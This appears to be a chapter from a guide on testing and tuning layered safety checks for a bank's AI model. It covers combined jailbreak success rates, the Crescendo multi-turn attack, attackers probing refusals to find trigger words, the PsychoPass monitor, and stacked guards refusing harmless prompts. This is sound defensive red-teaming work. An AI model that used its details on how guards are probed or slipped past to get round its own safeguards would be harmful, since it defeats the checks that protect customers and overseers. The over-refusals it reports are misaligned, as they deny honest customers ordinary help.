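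Attacking the whole system is the surest way to find out what the layers achieve. Alotaibi and Ahmed put six safeguards around Vicuna-7B and first attacked each one separately. All six failed on 47% of the forbidden goals. When they attacked the six together, the attacks succeeded on 57% of the goals. They attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards and conclude that estimates based on separate tests are too optimistic.

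Chance probably explains part of that gap. The same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on about 74% of the goals, but not on the same goals each time. The correlation between runs was 0.62, so by the formula above, two runs would both succeed on about 67%. Counting only the goals on which several separate runs all succeeded therefore lowers the estimate even if the safeguards do nothing. The estimate is still unreliable, but the gap is weak evidence that the safeguards interfere with each other.

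### False alarms across layers

If four checks each flag 1% of acceptable requests independently, and any one of them can stop a message, together they flag

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

If four checks each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable requests, and their errors are independent, together they flag about 39,000 of every million acceptable requests. If all four flag the same requests, the total stays at 1%. Overlap therefore reduces the number of honest customers affected, but it also makes extra layers less useful against attacks.

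The bank could refuse a message only when two checks both flag it. Two independent checks with false positive rates of 1% would then wrongly stop 0.01% of acceptable requests. But an attack would get through if either check missed it, so two independent checks that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 36%.

Layers can also cause refusals that no single layer causes. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble forbidden ones. Separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the prompts between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that every safeguard had allowed on its own. One safeguard adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse, and another works like SmoothLLM. Together they seem to have made the model more cautious than either did alone.

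A newer model behind milder safeguards would probably refuse far fewer prompts. But the bank can't calculate its own refusal rate from the makers' figures for each check, so it has to measure it by running ordinary messages through the complete system.

### What to do after a detection

A flagged message is often harmless, so the response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how easily the bank can undo a mistake.

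| Response | Evidence that would justify it | What an honest customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | An unclear request, where the reply would change the decision | A few seconds |
| Block the answer | A high guard score or a close fingerprint match | One answer |
| Limit the rate | Many similar attempts in a short time | Time |
| Reduce capabilities | Repeated attempts at the same forbidden aim | Transfers and password changes through the assistant |
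| Send to human review | Conflicting evidence, or a risk of serious harm | Time and some privacy |
| Suspend access to the assistant | Deliberate misuse that staff have confirmed | The whole service |

The customer who sent Requests A and B has twice asked how to get into his sister's account, and the first time he said that she mustn't know. The bank could stop the assistant from changing passwords for him. If the bank can identify the sister, it could also ask her to confirm any login to her account from a new device. This would protect her even if he gets the steps from a public chatbot, and it would do him little harm if she has asked him for help.

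Staff time limits human review. In the earlier example, a check raised 10,089 alarms for a million requests. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 336 hours, so the bank should send staff only the cases that automated checks can't settle.

A referral to human review also protects nobody until a person acts on it. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions when referrals counted as catches, and 9.8% when they counted as misses. A bank that lets the assistant answer while a case waits for review should use the stricter count.

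If staff suspend a customer's access to the assistant, they should leave his ordinary banking alone unless they have separate evidence of fraud, because he still has to pay his bills. He should also be able to appeal to a person who didn't make the original decision, so the bank must keep the relevant log entries until the time for an appeal has passed.

A successful appeal should restore the customer's access straight away, but it shouldn't automatically change the guard. Otherwise, a thief with a convincing story could use appeals to get forbidden wording into the store of harmless examples. The bank also can't use the number of successful appeals as its false positive rate, because many people who are refused one answer will telephone instead of appealing.

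### What a refusal reveals

If the assistant immediately answers Request A with "I can't help you enter an account without its owner's knowledge", an honest customer learns what the problem is, but the man who sent Request A also learns which words to remove. Without those words, his request is close to Request B.

Even a refusal without a reason lets an attacker test one wording after another. A similarity score would help him more, because he could see which changes brought his prompt closer to the threshold. The bank should therefore keep scores, thresholds and the names of checks out of its replies.

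Delaying the reply slows this search. If the bank holds every flagged message for ten minutes, twenty attempts take more than three hours. But in the earlier example, with 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, malicious users would wait 15 hours in total and honest users about 1,670 hours. Delaying replies only after the bank has refused several requests with the same aim would spare most honest users the wait.

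The bank could also give the same reply to everyone it refuses, whichever check stopped them. This hides the reason from an attacker, though he can still tell that he didn't get the login steps. It also hides the reason from an honest customer who wants to get into his own account without his card. He may not realise that the assistant misunderstood him, and so may not try again or appeal.

A reasonable compromise is to explain the permitted alternative without revealing what triggered the refusal. The assistant could say that it can't give login steps for this request, explain how an owner authorises someone, and offer a way to contact a person. This gives the attacker little while still letting the honest brother get help for his sister.

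### Early warning of persistent attackers

Ozmen and Majumdar argue that ordinary filters block harmful content but leave the attacker free to try again. Their system, PsychoPass, is meant to warn the service early enough that it can intervene before the model produces a harmful answer.

PsychoPass turns each message and reply into an embedding and treats the conversation as a path through those points. It measures the length of the path, the distance from start to end, and how the movement changes over time. One of its measures, directness, is the distance from start to end divided by the length of the path. A path of length 10 has a directness of 0.8 if it ends 8 from its start, and 0.2 if it ends 2 from its start.

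One study created 7,525 conversations with four models using Crescendo, an automated attack that begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a forbidden one. About 70% of the attacks succeeded. A classifier trained on the paths the conversations took could tell successful attacks from failed ones with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.99.

Most of that success came from counting turns. Failed attacks always continued to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. They identified this problem themselves, and their warning applies to other monitors too.

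For comparison, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 on all six turns and 0.49 on the first four. These scores are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because every conversation in the test was an attack. A guard that flagged all of them equally would score 0.5, even though a bank would want every one flagged.

For the same reason, the experiment can't show how often PsychoPass would flag an honest customer. A person sorting out a relative's affairs may also begin with general questions and become more specific. Ozmen and Majumdar didn't test any interventions, so we don't know whether a warning would discourage anyone. They suggest using the score to make other filters more sensitive as a conversation develops. The bank could try this by lowering the guard's threshold for the next message, but the evidence is too weak to justify suspending a customer.

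### A test protocol

Defences with strong published scores have often failed against testers who could adapt their attacks. The bank therefore needs a test that lets testers adapt their attacks to its defences and also measures the harm to ordinary customers.

Before testing, staff should write down how they will label ambiguous requests such as Request B, and whether a referral to a person counts as a catch. In Yang's study, changing the rule for referrals reversed five conclusions. Staff should also record which model version answered each request. When Yang requested one version of a judge, a different version answered 50 of the 112 batches.

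The test should use kinds of rewriting that don't appear in the training data. If the training data contain 900 translations of forbidden requests and the test contains another 100, a high score is mainly evidence that the guard recognises translations. Staff could instead train it on translations and invented stories, then test it on requests that leave out the incriminating detail, as Request B does.

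In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the success rate depended strongly on the type of attack. Their first attack combined ready-made sentences around the forbidden request, and only 3% of attempts succeeded against a guard model. In the second, a language model read the replies and rewrote the request, and 19% succeeded. The second attack tried about 24 prompts per goal and the first about 720, so extra prompts can't explain the second's higher success rate. The guard apparently detected the ready-made sentences more reliably than the request itself.

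Each forbidden request in the test needs an acceptable one that resembles it. Request A could be paired with the question from the man who wants to get into his own account without his card. A guard that only reacts to the words "get into" and "account" will do badly on this pair, but it could pass a test whose acceptable requests are all about opening hours.

To compare guards fairly, staff should set them all to the same false positive rate, using the bank's own traffic. A guard that catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of customers may be worse for the bank than one that catches 85% and flags 0.1%. A threshold chosen on other data may produce a different false positive rate on the bank's traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe to block about 1% of general instructions, and it then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their main test.

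Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many test requests. If a guard raises no false alarms on 3,000 randomly chosen acceptable requests, the bank can be about 95% confident that the guard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. A test with 100 acceptable requests can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. The closely matched requests need a separate score because they are much harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

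Testers should then attack the complete pipeline, knowing how it works and reading its replies. They should be free to change methods, and to open new accounts if real attackers could. Staff should report the share of forbidden goals that testers achieve within one, five and twenty attempts, and how many hours the testers spent. A success rate per attempt can be misleading, because someone who fails nineteen times and then gets the login steps has a rate of only 5% but has still achieved the goal. Repeating the test with each layer removed in turn shows which layers stop attacks that the others miss.

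The tests also need a judge for the answers, and an automated one can skew the results by refusing to grade some of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. A second judge found 167 of those harmful, so counting the ungraded answers as safe would have made the defences look better than they were. A person should read every answer that the judge won't grade and a random sample of the rest.

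Finally, the results should include delay and cost. *SoK*, the independent comparison of guards, measures delay as the increase in the model's average response time when the guard is added. If a pipeline sends only some messages to a slow check, the average understates how long those customers wait. For example, if 5% of customers wait an extra 6.8 seconds, the average rises by only 0.34 seconds, so the bank should also report how long the slowest replies take. Its cost figures should include staff time spent on reviews and appeals, which may cost more than the computing.
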